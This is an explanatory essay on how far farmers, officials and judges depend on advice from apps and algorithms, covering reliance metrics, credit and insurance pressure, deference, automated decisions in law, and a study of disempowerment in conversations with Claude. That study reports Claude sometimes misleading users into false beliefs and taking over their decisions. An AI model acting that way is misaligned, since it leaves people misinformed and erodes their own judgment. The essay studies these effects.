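Suppose there are two good maize varieties, and 45% of farmers buy variety A without advice, 55% buy it if a text recommends A, and 25% buy it if the text recommends B. Recommending A has an influence of only 10 points compared with no advice, but dependence on content, the difference between the two recommendations, is 30 points. The choice of which variety to recommend therefore changes what 30 farmers in a hundred buy, or more if some react against the advice. A dependence of 0 points would mean that farmers do the same thing whichever recommendation they get, and 100 would mean that whoever writes the text in effect chooses the seed.

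When advice is an amount, researchers can give two groups different advice and divide the difference in what they did by the difference in what they were told. If farmers apply 118 kg on average after advice to use 120, and 130 kg after advice to use 160, the result is 12 / 40, or 0.3. In the South Korean pension experiment, it was about 0.37. Researchers don't need to know people's initial plans, so this method avoids most of the problems with the weight of advice. It also separates the effect of a message's content from its effect as a reminder, because everyone gets a message.

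To estimate dependence on content, a service has to choose at random which recommendation each farmer gets. One Acre Fund came close to this in its 2018 trial, in which some farmers got texts about lime and others got texts about lime and a nitrogen fertiliser. Comparing how much of the fertiliser the two groups bought shows the effect of recommending it to people who were getting texts anyway. But no text recommended a rival fertiliser, so the trial could not show how farmers would have responded to one.

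A service can fairly randomise between two recommendations only if a competent agronomist who knew what the service knows about the farm could honestly give either. Two approved seed varieties with similar results in local trials would qualify, as would two planting dates a week apart when the forecast is unclear. The service should also tell farmers that it is comparing recommendations and let them opt out. If one group starts to do clearly worse, the service should stop the trial and tell everyone.

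These limits restrict what a service can learn. It can't send farmers harmful advice, such as spraying fomesafen on sesame, to see how many follow it, so it can't directly measure how much people depend on it when it is badly wrong. Farmers may also follow advice about two similar seeds because they don't mind which one they plant. The same farmers might be much less willing to follow advice to give up maize.

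### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

High dependence on content is good if the advice is good. To judge whether people rely on advice appropriately, researchers need to know whether the person or the advice was right. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) have people decide before and after seeing the advice, then calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

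Suppose farmers make 200 decisions about whether to plant this week or next:

| Farmer's first choice | Advice | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 30/60, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 30/40, or 75%. A simpler measure is the share of correct advice that farmers followed, which is 110/140, or 79%. But in 80 of those 110 cases the farmer's first choice was already right, so following the advice didn't require changing it. For this reason, Schemmer and colleagues leave out all cases where the advice agrees with the person's first choice.

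Both scores matter because changing how a service presents its advice can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people who saw explanations without examples, but worse at sticking to their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. A combined score can hide such differences. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about 40% of the time with or without them. The overall gain probably came from people following more of the advice, right or wrong.

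The two scores can also mislead when read separately. Schemmer and colleagues tested them on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, people switched to correct advice 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. They therefore followed wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as correct advice. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people followed correct advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time, a modest sign that they could tell the two apart.

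Researchers don't agree on what to call these outcomes. According to a table in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. A service that reports either term should therefore also give the underlying counts.

### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases

In the example, farmers followed wrong advice in 10 of the 40 cases where they had been right at first. This apparent overreliance doesn't necessarily mean they should trust the advice less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two problems: following advice too often or too rarely overall, and following it in the wrong cases.

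They start with the cases where the person and the advice disagree, of which there are 100 here. Suppose half of these are on well-drained fields and half on low-lying ones that stay wet, which the service doesn't know about:

| | Advice right | Farmer right |
|---|---|---|
| Well-drained fields | 45 | 5 |
| Low-lying fields | 15 | 35 |

The best rule is to follow the advice on well-drained fields and ignore it on low-lying ones. That gives 45 + 35 right decisions, plus the 80 where the farmer and the advice were both right from the start, for 160 out of 200, or 80%. Guo and colleagues call this the rational benchmark. Their baseline is the better of always following the advice (right 70% of the time) and never following it (60%). Farmers who know their fields could therefore gain up to 10 percentage points over the baseline by choosing when to follow the advice.

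The actual farmers were right in 140 cases, or 70%, which is no better than if they had copied the advice every time. They followed it in 40 of the 100 disagreements, but under the best rule they would have followed it in 50. If those 40 had all been on well-drained fields, the best possible choice, the farmers would have been right in 152 cases on average, or 76%. So following the advice too rarely lowered their accuracy by 4 percentage points (80 − 76), and following it on the wrong fields lowered it by another 6 (76 − 70). They relied on the advice too little overall, even though they sometimes followed it when it was wrong.

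The two problems have different remedies. Telling farmers how often the service is right might help with the first. For the second, it would be more useful to tell them that the advice doesn't account for waterlogged fields.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it slightly too often, but this reduced their performance very little, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little by combining their judgment with the AI's. Low scores in that experiment therefore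 reflected the task more than the participants' decisions.

The method can also measure results in money instead of right answers. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal planting dates might cost a farmer $5, while spraying the wrong herbicide kills her crop, but Schemmer and colleagues' scores count each as one mistake.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these measures of appropriate reliance come from tasks with known correct answers. A farmer who plants this week never finds out what she would have harvested by planting next week, and a poor harvest may only be due to bad weather.

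A service can still audit questions whose answers somebody can check, such as which pest is in a photo or whether a herbicide kills sesame. The two scores would be meaningful for those questions, but they may not apply to sowing dates, where farmers have less to check the advice against. For doses, some farmers could try both their own planned dose and the recommended one on strips of the same field, which would give a fairly direct answer for that field and season.

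Otherwise, researchers can only measure average effects. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of advice as the reduction in people's expected losses when they see it, and estimates this by comparing people who saw the advice with others who judged the same cases without it. When people sorted fraudulent emails from real ones, showing them a model's prediction lowered their accuracy from about 79% to 76%. When they identified objects in blurry pictures, showing them a shortlist of likely answers raised their accuracy from about 77% to 85%. These tasks had known correct answers, but a farm trial can make the same comparison using profits. If farmers who get the advice earn more on average than those who don't, the advice helped, even if nobody knows the best decision for any one field.

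In another experiment with the emails, people followed 96% of the predictions they had asked for and 85% of those that appeared unasked. Both groups were about equally accurate, so the higher agreement had no measurable benefit. It would also be unfair to compare a chatbot that answers farmers' questions with a text service on agreement alone.

### What a service should report

An advisory service doesn't need every measure for every message. But for its main recommendations it should publish at least the figures below, shown here with invented results:

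| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| People due to get the advice, and the shares who received and opened it | 800 farmers; 95% received it and 60% opened it |
| Share who acted as recommended, with and without the advice | 80% and 74% |
| Influence, with its confidence interval | 6 points (2 to 10) |
| How the service knows what people did | Field visits to both groups |
| For advice about amounts, how far people moved | 40% not at all, 35% part of the way, 15% all the way, 10% past it or away from it |
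| Dependence on content, where two recommendations are defensible | 30 points |
| In an audit of checkable questions, the share who switched to correct advice and the share who resisted wrong advice | 50% (30 of 60) and 75% (30 of 40) |
| Wrong recommendations sent, and how many people acted on them | 3 messages to 240 farmers, of whom 90 acted |
| Average profit and share of farmers with heavy losses, in both groups | $310 and $306; 5% and 5% |

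No single action counts as following a forecast, so for forecasts the service should instead report how much people changed their plans, with separate figures for those who had expected something better than the forecast and those who had expected something worse. If the figures come from surveys, the service should check some of the answers against records, because the advice can change what people say they did.

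The control group is the most demanding requirement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 74% to 80%, a service needs about 770 farmers in each group, which is manageable for one with tens of thousands of users. Detecting a rise from 30% to 32%, which is closer to what texts achieved in East Africa, takes about 8,400 in each. New services can often get a control group by enrolling farmers in random order and comparing the early ones with those still waiting. A service should not hold back an urgent pest warning for a trial, but it can randomise who gets a second reminder. Without a control group, a service can report that 80% of farmers acted as it recommended, but it should not claim that they did so because of the advice.

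## When does an optional recommendation become the decision?

Asha, Ruth and Grace each follow 95% of the recommendations they get from a farming app. Asha checks every one against what she knows about her fields and nearly always agrees. Ruth gave up checking after two good years because she would rather spend the time on her cattle, and she can stop using the app whenever she likes. Grace can't tell whether the advice is good, and the company that runs the app lends her money for seed only if she follows it.

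The follow rate doesn't distinguish these farmers, but they would behave very differently if the app got worse. Suppose it starts recommending a seed that rots in wet ground, and all three farm low-lying land. Asha rejects the seed. Ruth plants it, loses part of her harvest and stops using the app. Grace also plants it, and plants it again the next year because she still needs the loan, even though she knows by then that the advice is bad.

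Grace formally decides what to plant, but in practice she cannot change the outcome. Her choice is therefore nominal, and the recommendation is the de facto decision.

### A test with five conditions

These questions help to find people in Grace's position:

| Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Does what people do depend on what the service recommends? | Randomly give them one of two equally defensible recommendations and compare what they do |
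| Can they assess the advice? | Show them plans with known mistakes, with no crop at stake, and count the mistakes they catch |
| Can they afford to refuse? | Add up the credit, insurance and sales they would lose, and check which other lenders and sellers they could use |
| Do they have time to consider? | Compare the time between the advice and the deadline with the time a check takes |
| After a bad result, do people who followed the advice and people who didn't face similar blame? | Read the contracts and compare what happens to each group |

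An optional recommendation becomes the de facto decision when people can't judge it, or when cost, time pressure or fear of blame makes them follow advice they disagree with. Farmers whose actions depend on an app's recommendation may just find it convincing, but if they would do the same thing whatever the app recommended, the recommendation can't be the decision.

To find out whether farmers can refuse a recommendation in practice, a service could ask them in confidence, before they act, if they think it is right for their land. Suppose 80 of 100 farmers agree with it and follow it, and 20 disagree. If 3 of those 20 follow it anyway, the follow rate is 83% and refusal is clearly possible. If 17 do, the follow rate is 97%, but most of the farmers who wanted to refuse didn't.

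This check would miss farmers who can't judge the advice and have no opinion to report. Measuring their trust in the adviser wouldn't help much either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with an adviser in a simulation. Some advisers missed a mistake, which they or an AI assistant then corrected, so everyone got a valid schedule. People still trusted the adviser less if they had seen a mistake, and they gave the AI no extra credit for fixing it. An adviser who corrects mistakes out of sight may therefore seem more reliable than one who corrects them openly.

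### When the adviser is also the lender

One Acre Fund sells farmers seed and fertiliser on credit and also advises them. According to IDH (2018), an organisation that promotes sustainable trade, farmers who join must take a basic bundle of services and can add optional extras. In *Can Smallholder Extension Transform African Agriculture?*, Deutschmann, Duru and colleagues (2019) report that each farmer decides how much of her land to enrol, and that members of a group of 8 to 12 are jointly responsible for repaying their loans.

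When advice comes as a bundle, it can make sense to follow a part that one knows is wrong. Suppose the whole bundle earns a farmer an extra $60 a season, even though it includes $15 of fertiliser that her soil doesn't need. If refusing the fertiliser means losing the rest, she should take it, so being able to assess the advice doesn't help her.

Farmers who refuse One Acre Fund's whole bundle also give up income. In a randomised trial in western Kenya, Deutschmann and colleagues found that the bundle raised maize production by 26% and profits by 16%. One of the researchers worked for One Acre Fund, which managed the data collection, but field staff weighed samples of the harvest instead of relying on farmers' reports. Other credit is scarce. In one Kenyan study area, Innovations for Poverty Action found that only 8% of farmers had taken a bank loan in the previous year, though 25% had borrowed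 from a moneylender, relative or friend in the past three months.

Still, most of these farmers' neighbours manage without the bundle, since One Acre Fund typically serves 20–30% of the farmers in the village clusters where it works, though those who join may need it more. Farmers whom the trial admitted in 2017 were no more likely to enrol in 2018 than farmers who had to wait, which suggests that joining once doesn't trap people. The comparison is imperfect because the waiting farmers were offered a discount, and the farmers admitted in 2017 did enrol more land in 2018. Farmers rarely enrol all their land, so they can keep using their own methods on the rest and compare harvests.

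The loan may add some pressure. Each week, field officers record whether farmers repay and attend meetings, and how they plant, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. The records are meant for judging staff, but a borrower may still feel watched. If she ignores the advice and her crop fails, her group may have to cover her loan, so the other members have a reason to want her to follow the advice. But One Acre Fund insures the crop and forgives part of the loan if the harvest fails.

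The lime texts were much easier to ignore. Lime was an extra, and Fabregas and colleagues report that the texts arrived before the ordering season, so farmers had time to think. In the 2018 trial, about two-thirds of the farmers who got the texts ordered no lime. The same organisation can therefore let farmers refuse one recommendation while making another a condition of the loan.

### When the insurer asks what you did

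In the United States, federal crop insurance makes it risky to depart from accepted advice. The USDA Risk Management Agency, which runs the scheme, warns farmers in its leaflet *Good Farming Practices Protect Your Investment in Crop Insurance* that it will reduce a payout by any part of the loss that came from failing to follow good practice. It advises them to write down what their crop consultant recommends and keep the receipts.

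The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Good Farming Practice Determination Standards Handbook* (2024), which applies from the 2025 crop year, requires the farmer to prove that what she did was good practice. Being unable to afford what experts recommended is not an excuse.

Such a rule has a sensible purpose, because an insured farmer might otherwise skip a precaution and leave the insurer to pay for the damage. But it can also push her into following advice that isn't worth the money. Suppose a recommended fungicide costs $3,000 and has a 5% chance of saving $40,000 of crop. It saves $2,000 on average, so it isn't worth the price. Suppose there is also a 4% chance that she loses $40,000 of crop to something the fungicide couldn't have prevented, and that the insurer would blame her failure to spray and refuse to pay. That adds $1,600 to the expected cost of not spraying, bringing it to $3,600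 and making spraying cheaper on average.

The rules leave her some room to disagree. Where experts differ, it counts in her favour if she, or farmers in similar circumstances, have long used her method and got normal yields. She also has 30 days to ask the agency to review the insurer's decision. Following advice doesn't fully protect her, because she needs a second expert to support her method if the first also sells her supplies. The approved experts are all people, such as university agronomists and certified crop advisers, so a farmer who followed an app would still need a human expert or published material to support its advice. For now, she is under pressure to follow the accepted view among experts, which may differ from her app's recommendation.

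A seller's guarantee can create pressure to follow that company's advice. Co-Alliance (2023), an American farm supplier, offered maize and soybean growers a payment if their harvest fell short of a target. To qualify, they had to buy all the required products from Co-Alliance, apply them as it recommended and hold crop insurance. The payment was $10 or $20 an acre, depending on the shortfall. In Co-Alliance's example, the target was 195 bushels of maize an acre, worth $780 at $4 a bushel. A farmer who refused the plan therefore gave up a possible payment of 1–3% of her revenue, which most farmers could afford to lose.

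Growers Edge runs this guarantee and others like it. *GROWMARK and Growers Edge Partner to Develop Yield Guarantee Program for Farmers* (AgriTechTomorrow, 2019) describes one based partly on the company's AI platform. Growers Edge's *Crop Plan Warranty*, a marketing page for sellers, says that farmers commit to following the plan and that they re-enrol 78% of their acres the next year. The page presents this rate as loyalty, but farmers could equally re-enrol out of habit or because they like the guarantee. The rate does not show whether they thought the products were right for their land.

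### When the tractor carries out the advice

A prescription map is a file that sets how much a seed drill or fertiliser spreader applies at each point in a field. The machine tracks its position by satellite and changes the rate as it moves. If the map recommends a rate for each 10-metre by 10-metre square, a 40-hectare field has 4,000 recommendations. Checking each one for ten seconds would take the farmer about 11 hours. In practice, she looks at the whole map, perhaps compares it with last year's harvest, and decides whether to load it. If she loads it, the records will show that she followed 4,000 recommendations, although she made only one decision.

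Bayer, which sells seed and pesticides, has combined such prescriptions with a new way of charging for its products. It predicts a yield from the farm's own data and the company's research, then refunds part of the price if the harvest falls short or takes a share of the gain if the harvest does better (Unglesbee 2019, *Outcome-Based Pricing*).

Up to 250 American farmers volunteered for two pilots, according to Farmers Weekly's *How farmers may benefit from new way of paying for pesticides*. In the seed pilot, they chose among four or five pricing plans with different levels of risk. Every plan came with a prescription for seed rate, drilling and crop protection. All the farmers had to use Bayer's FieldView software, which can record what a farmer applies, where and when, so Bayer can see who departs from the prescription.

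The fungicide pilot gave farmers a good way to assess the advice. Each left an unsprayed strip inside the field, and the harvester's records showed how much the fungicide had added to the yield. A farmer with a prescription map could do the same by sowing one strip at her usual rate. The software could also log how often farmers edit a map before loading it, which would help show whether they are making the decision themselves.

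FieldView's ordinary terms leave the responsibility with the farmer. Climate LLC (2023), the Bayer company behind it, states that its recommendations come from models, that it does not guarantee results, and that customers should consult a professional before making farming decisions. So a farmer who follows the advice gets no more protection from these terms than one who ignores it. The terms satisfy the condition about blame, but a company would also write them this way if it expected farmers to follow the advice and didn't want to pay when it was wrong.

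### In defence of deferring

Ruth, who follows the app without checking, might say that handing over the decision was itself a good decision. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument for this view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He was writing mainly about law and government, but the argument also applies to advice. He argued that an authority is normally justified if people are more likely to do what they already have reason to do when they follow its directions than when they decide for themselves. They should then let its directions replace their own judgment, instead of weighing the two together.

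Suppose a farmer faces a series of choices between two options, and an app recommends one each time. She is right 60% of the time, the app is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In every 100 choices, they disagree on 44 on average, and the app is right in 32 of those. If she always follows the app, she gets 80 right. If she follows it in half of the disagreements, picked at random, she gets 70. Overriding the app makes her worse off unless she can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong.

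Whether an adviser passes Raz's test depends on who is following it. One Acre Fund's bundle does well on the test. Deutschmann and colleagues found similar yield gains across the whole sample, though profit gains were slightly smaller for the most successful farmers. The AI business adviser in Kenya does badly for owners of weaker businesses, who lost money by having it. Once Grace's seed rots, she no longer has Raz's justification for following the app, but she still has to follow it to get the loan.

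Raz also allowed that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding correctly. Many people would apply this to deciding whether to leave a husband, though few would apply it to choosing a dose of urea.

### Steering that people don't notice

Raz's argument doesn't cover a danger that the legal scholar Karen Yeung described in a 2017 paper. A nudge presents choices in a way that makes people more likely to pick one, without forbidding the others. Yeung argued that software can turn this into a "hypernudge" by learning from data about each person and continually adjusting what that person sees. For example, an app might detect that a farmer usually buys the first seed on its list, then put the seed most profitable for the company at the top. She can still choose any seed, without penalty or time pressure, but she doesn't know that the list is steering her. A notice asking her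 to consent to the use of her data would hardly help.

The British and Google DeepMind studies gave little sign that personalisation makes a chatbot's advice much more powerful. But neither study tested the kind of system closer to what Yeung had in mind, one that spends months learning how to sell something to one person.

A better test would compare a recommendation's actual effect on what people do with the effect they think it has. Suppose recommending one seed instead of another changes what 30 farmers in 100 buy, but only 5 in 100 say the recommendation affected them. Most of the influence would then have gone unnoticed.

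### When people hand decisions to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of people who may be giving up their own judgment to a chatbot. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Deferring to someone is disempowering only if it has one of these effects, so Raz's kind of deference need not be disempowering.

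A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly an issue, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In the ratings for actions, asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, while handing over many decisions in different parts of one's life counted as severe.

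Anthropic's summary gives these rates:

| What Claude might distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 245 conversations | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | about 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | about 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Signs that people had acted against their own values were also rare, at 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. Typically, someone sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The true figure may be higher, because people who regret a message may not return to tell Claude.

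The rates for severe cases are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but by that measure, rating a moderate case as severe still counts as agreement. If the model rated 2% of the moderate cases for actions as severe, those mistakes alone would produce about 1 severe rating in 5,650 conversations, slightly more than the whole reported rate. The study also counts conversations, not people, so a few heavy users could account for many of the cases.

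The study probably provides little evidence about farming. Its filter removed purely technical conversations, and its scale for actions rates help with technical tasks as "none". It might therefore not count a farmer who let Claude choose all his herbicides as having handed over his decisions, even if, like Wu, he lost a crop by doing so.

Users seem to like having Claude decide for them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average where there were signs that people had acted against their values. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

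Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training might encourage Claude to take over decisions. They used a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. This didn't make Claude much more or less likely to take over, so the preference model didn't seem to cause the problem, but it didn't correct it either.

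About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers defined disempowerment, but it is still relevant to Raz's argument, because in relationships deciding for oneself may matter more than deciding well. Even excellent advice from a chatbot on when to end a marriage would not fully answer the objection that this may be a decision people should make for themselves.

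The evidence for Yeung's worry is more limited. Anthropic emphasises that users asked for verdicts and scripts and that Claude did not push them, so this was mostly not the hidden steering she described. But people who adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated the conversations highly, apparently unaware that Claude had misled them.

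## How often do officials and professionals overrule the machine?

When a clerk or a judge overrules a machine, someone else usually lives with the result, whereas a farmer who rejects good advice loses part of her own harvest. If a job-centre clerk puts a man in the wrong category, he misses out on training, but her salary doesn't change. Her manager is also more likely to question her for disagreeing with the computer than for agreeing with it.

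Officials can also have reasons to follow or reject a machine that don't depend on whether it is right. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the newspapers may report it, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. A machine's recommendation changes how much blame she risks, because she can cite it in her defense if she followed it, and her critics can cite it against her if she didn't.

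### Polish clerks and American judges

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered answers from fixed lists. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, describes 22 possible answers to the question about the main obstacle to finding work. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, each entry scored between 0 and 8 points, and the result determined what help the person could apply for. About 2% of people got profile I, 65% profile II and 33% profile III, which offered very little help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, say that people had no right of appeal.

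Clerks could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to government figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. At that rate, they would change about six profiles in every 1,000. Of those 1,000 people, 330 would be in profile III, and even if all six changes moved someone out of it, 98% of the people in it would stay there.

Panoptykon's researchers thought clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the computer was objective. But the figure may understate the clerks' influence. A clerk who wanted a different profile for someone could have chosen a different obstacle from the list of 22, and the records would show no disagreement with the computer.

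American judges have overruled risk scores far more often. From 2011, Kentucky's default was to release defendants with low or moderate scores before trial without making them pay bail. Judges could override the default by giving a reason, and Stevenson found in 2018 that they did so more than two-thirds of the time. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

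The Virginia scores concern sentencing, not release before trial. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac report that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also systematically departed from the recommendations. Overall, the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. According to the 2019 working paper, this was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. Many judges consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. A score that predicts only reoffending doesn't account for blame, so a judge can overrule it without disputing the prediction.

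### What judges do without the score

Like the uptake figures for farm advice, these override rates don't show what people would have done without the machine's advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age, charge and record to estimate the risk of releasing him before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw the PSA only in randomly chosen cases. In the preliminary data, seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It may have led to stricter decisions for men it rated as risky and more lenient ones for women, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

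A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 cases. The judge's decision on cash bail differed from the PSA's recommendation about 25% of the time when the judge saw the recommendation, and about 30% of the time when the judge didn't. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 5 percentage points, to about 75%.

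Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions in this court measurably more accurate. Following it every time would have made them worse, because the PSA recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble if released than the judge did. But researchers can observe only how released people behave, so they had to estimate a range for how many of the others could have been released without trouble.

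Judges may know what police wrote in the affidavit setting out their grounds for an arrest, which the PSA leaves out. *Triage Score* (2026) takes these affidavits into account, using data from a newer trial in Utah to assess and improve the PSA. Two men with the same charge and record get the same PSA score even if one affidavit describes a scuffle and the other a planned attack. The paper also points out that "release" means only that the judge did not require cash bail, so researchers may count a defendant as released when he is still in jail because of another case.

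### What a low override rate can mean

Two offices can have the same override rate even when one catches a much larger share of the computer's mistakes. Suppose each office handles 1,000 cases with a computer's help, and its staff overrule the computer 10 times, always correctly, for an override rate of 1%. If the computer was wrong 10 times in the first office, the staff there caught every mistake. If it was wrong 200 times in the second, the staff there missed 190.

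To tell them apart, a manager could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of the cases again without seeing the computer's answer. If their decisions differ from the computer's much more often than the first reviewers' did, automation bias is one likely explanation. Another is that the first reviewers also disagreed with the computer but thought it safer not to overrule it.

The American insurer UnitedHealth seems to have made it risky for staff to disagree with a computer program. One of its companies used the program, called nH Predict, to estimate how many days older patients would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In 2023, the medical news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, which is less than five hours on a prediction of 20 days. Employees who missed the target risked discipline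 or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the program only guided staff and did not decide what the company would pay for.

Patients' families sued, alleging that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, but that more than 90% of the appealed refusals were reversed. If both figures are right, appeals showed that about 18 in every 10,000 refusals were wrong. This is weak evidence about the other 9,982, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 90% is a poor estimate of the program's error rate, though lawyers and journalists have often used it as one.

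### When overruling makes things worse

Reviewers can add more mistakes than they correct if they overrule a machine that is more accurate than they are without knowing when it is wrong. Those who overrule it often are therefore not necessarily more careful.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in some American courts who could overrule a bail algorithm, and compared their overrides with what would have happened if the judges had followed it. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these did no better than if they had picked cases to overrule at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. An average override rate for the whole court would not show this difference.

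Overrides can also be unfair. Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score. The same summary describes places where human discretion corrected an algorithm's bias, so removing judges' discretion would not reliably make decisions fairer.

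In hospitals, frequent overrides often mean that the machine interrupts too much. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety warnings on their computers. Many warnings were irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring them was usually reasonable. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 50 warnings in a morning may dismiss the next one too, even if it is about a dangerous allergy.

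### When a score is legally a decision

European law restricts decisions that machines take alone, so it has had to settle when a machine's output counts as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly serious effects on her. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, there must be safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human step in and to contest the result.

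Article 22 protects people when someone else makes a decision about them. It doesn't cover a farmer who follows an app's advice on her own field, but it may cover her if a bank refuses her a loan because of a computer-generated score.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a German woman in that position. A lender had refused her a loan after getting negative information from SCHUFA, a company that scores how likely people are to repay. When she asked how it had worked out her score, SCHUFA explained the method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

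The court ruled that SCHUFA's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refused people with low scores in almost all cases, so the score already had a serious effect before any bank employee acted on it. The judges also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

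Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, stresses that much of this depends on the finding about what banks do. The ruling sets no percentage, so it is unclear what would happen if banks refused, say, 70% of people with low scores. The finding also shows only that banks' decisions agree with the scores, since banks might have refused many of these people anyway because of their incomes and debts. A court can reasonably accept this simpler evidence, because a person who wants to know why she was refused can't run an experiment to measure the score's influence.

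A further ruling in February 2025 strengthened the right to an explanation. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim to a court or regulator rather than refuse to answer.

Regulators also enforce the rule. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million, in part for letting software suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings without proper human review. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the case covers 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and that Uber will appeal.

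The EU may soon amend Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would replace the article's prohibition with something weaker. An April compromise draft in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps the prohibition but makes the exception for contracts easier to use, because a company could rely on it even if a human could have made the same decision. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, but the European Parliament still had to agree on its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The current Article 22 applies until they reach a deal.

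### What counts as human involvement in Britain

Britain has moved further from the original rule. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may automate most serious decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

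The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker, and treats a decision as automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The Polish clerks' decisions clearly would not count as automated under the weaker test, because the clerks could change any profile. But they almost never did, so it is doubtful that their involvement would count as meaningful under the general test.

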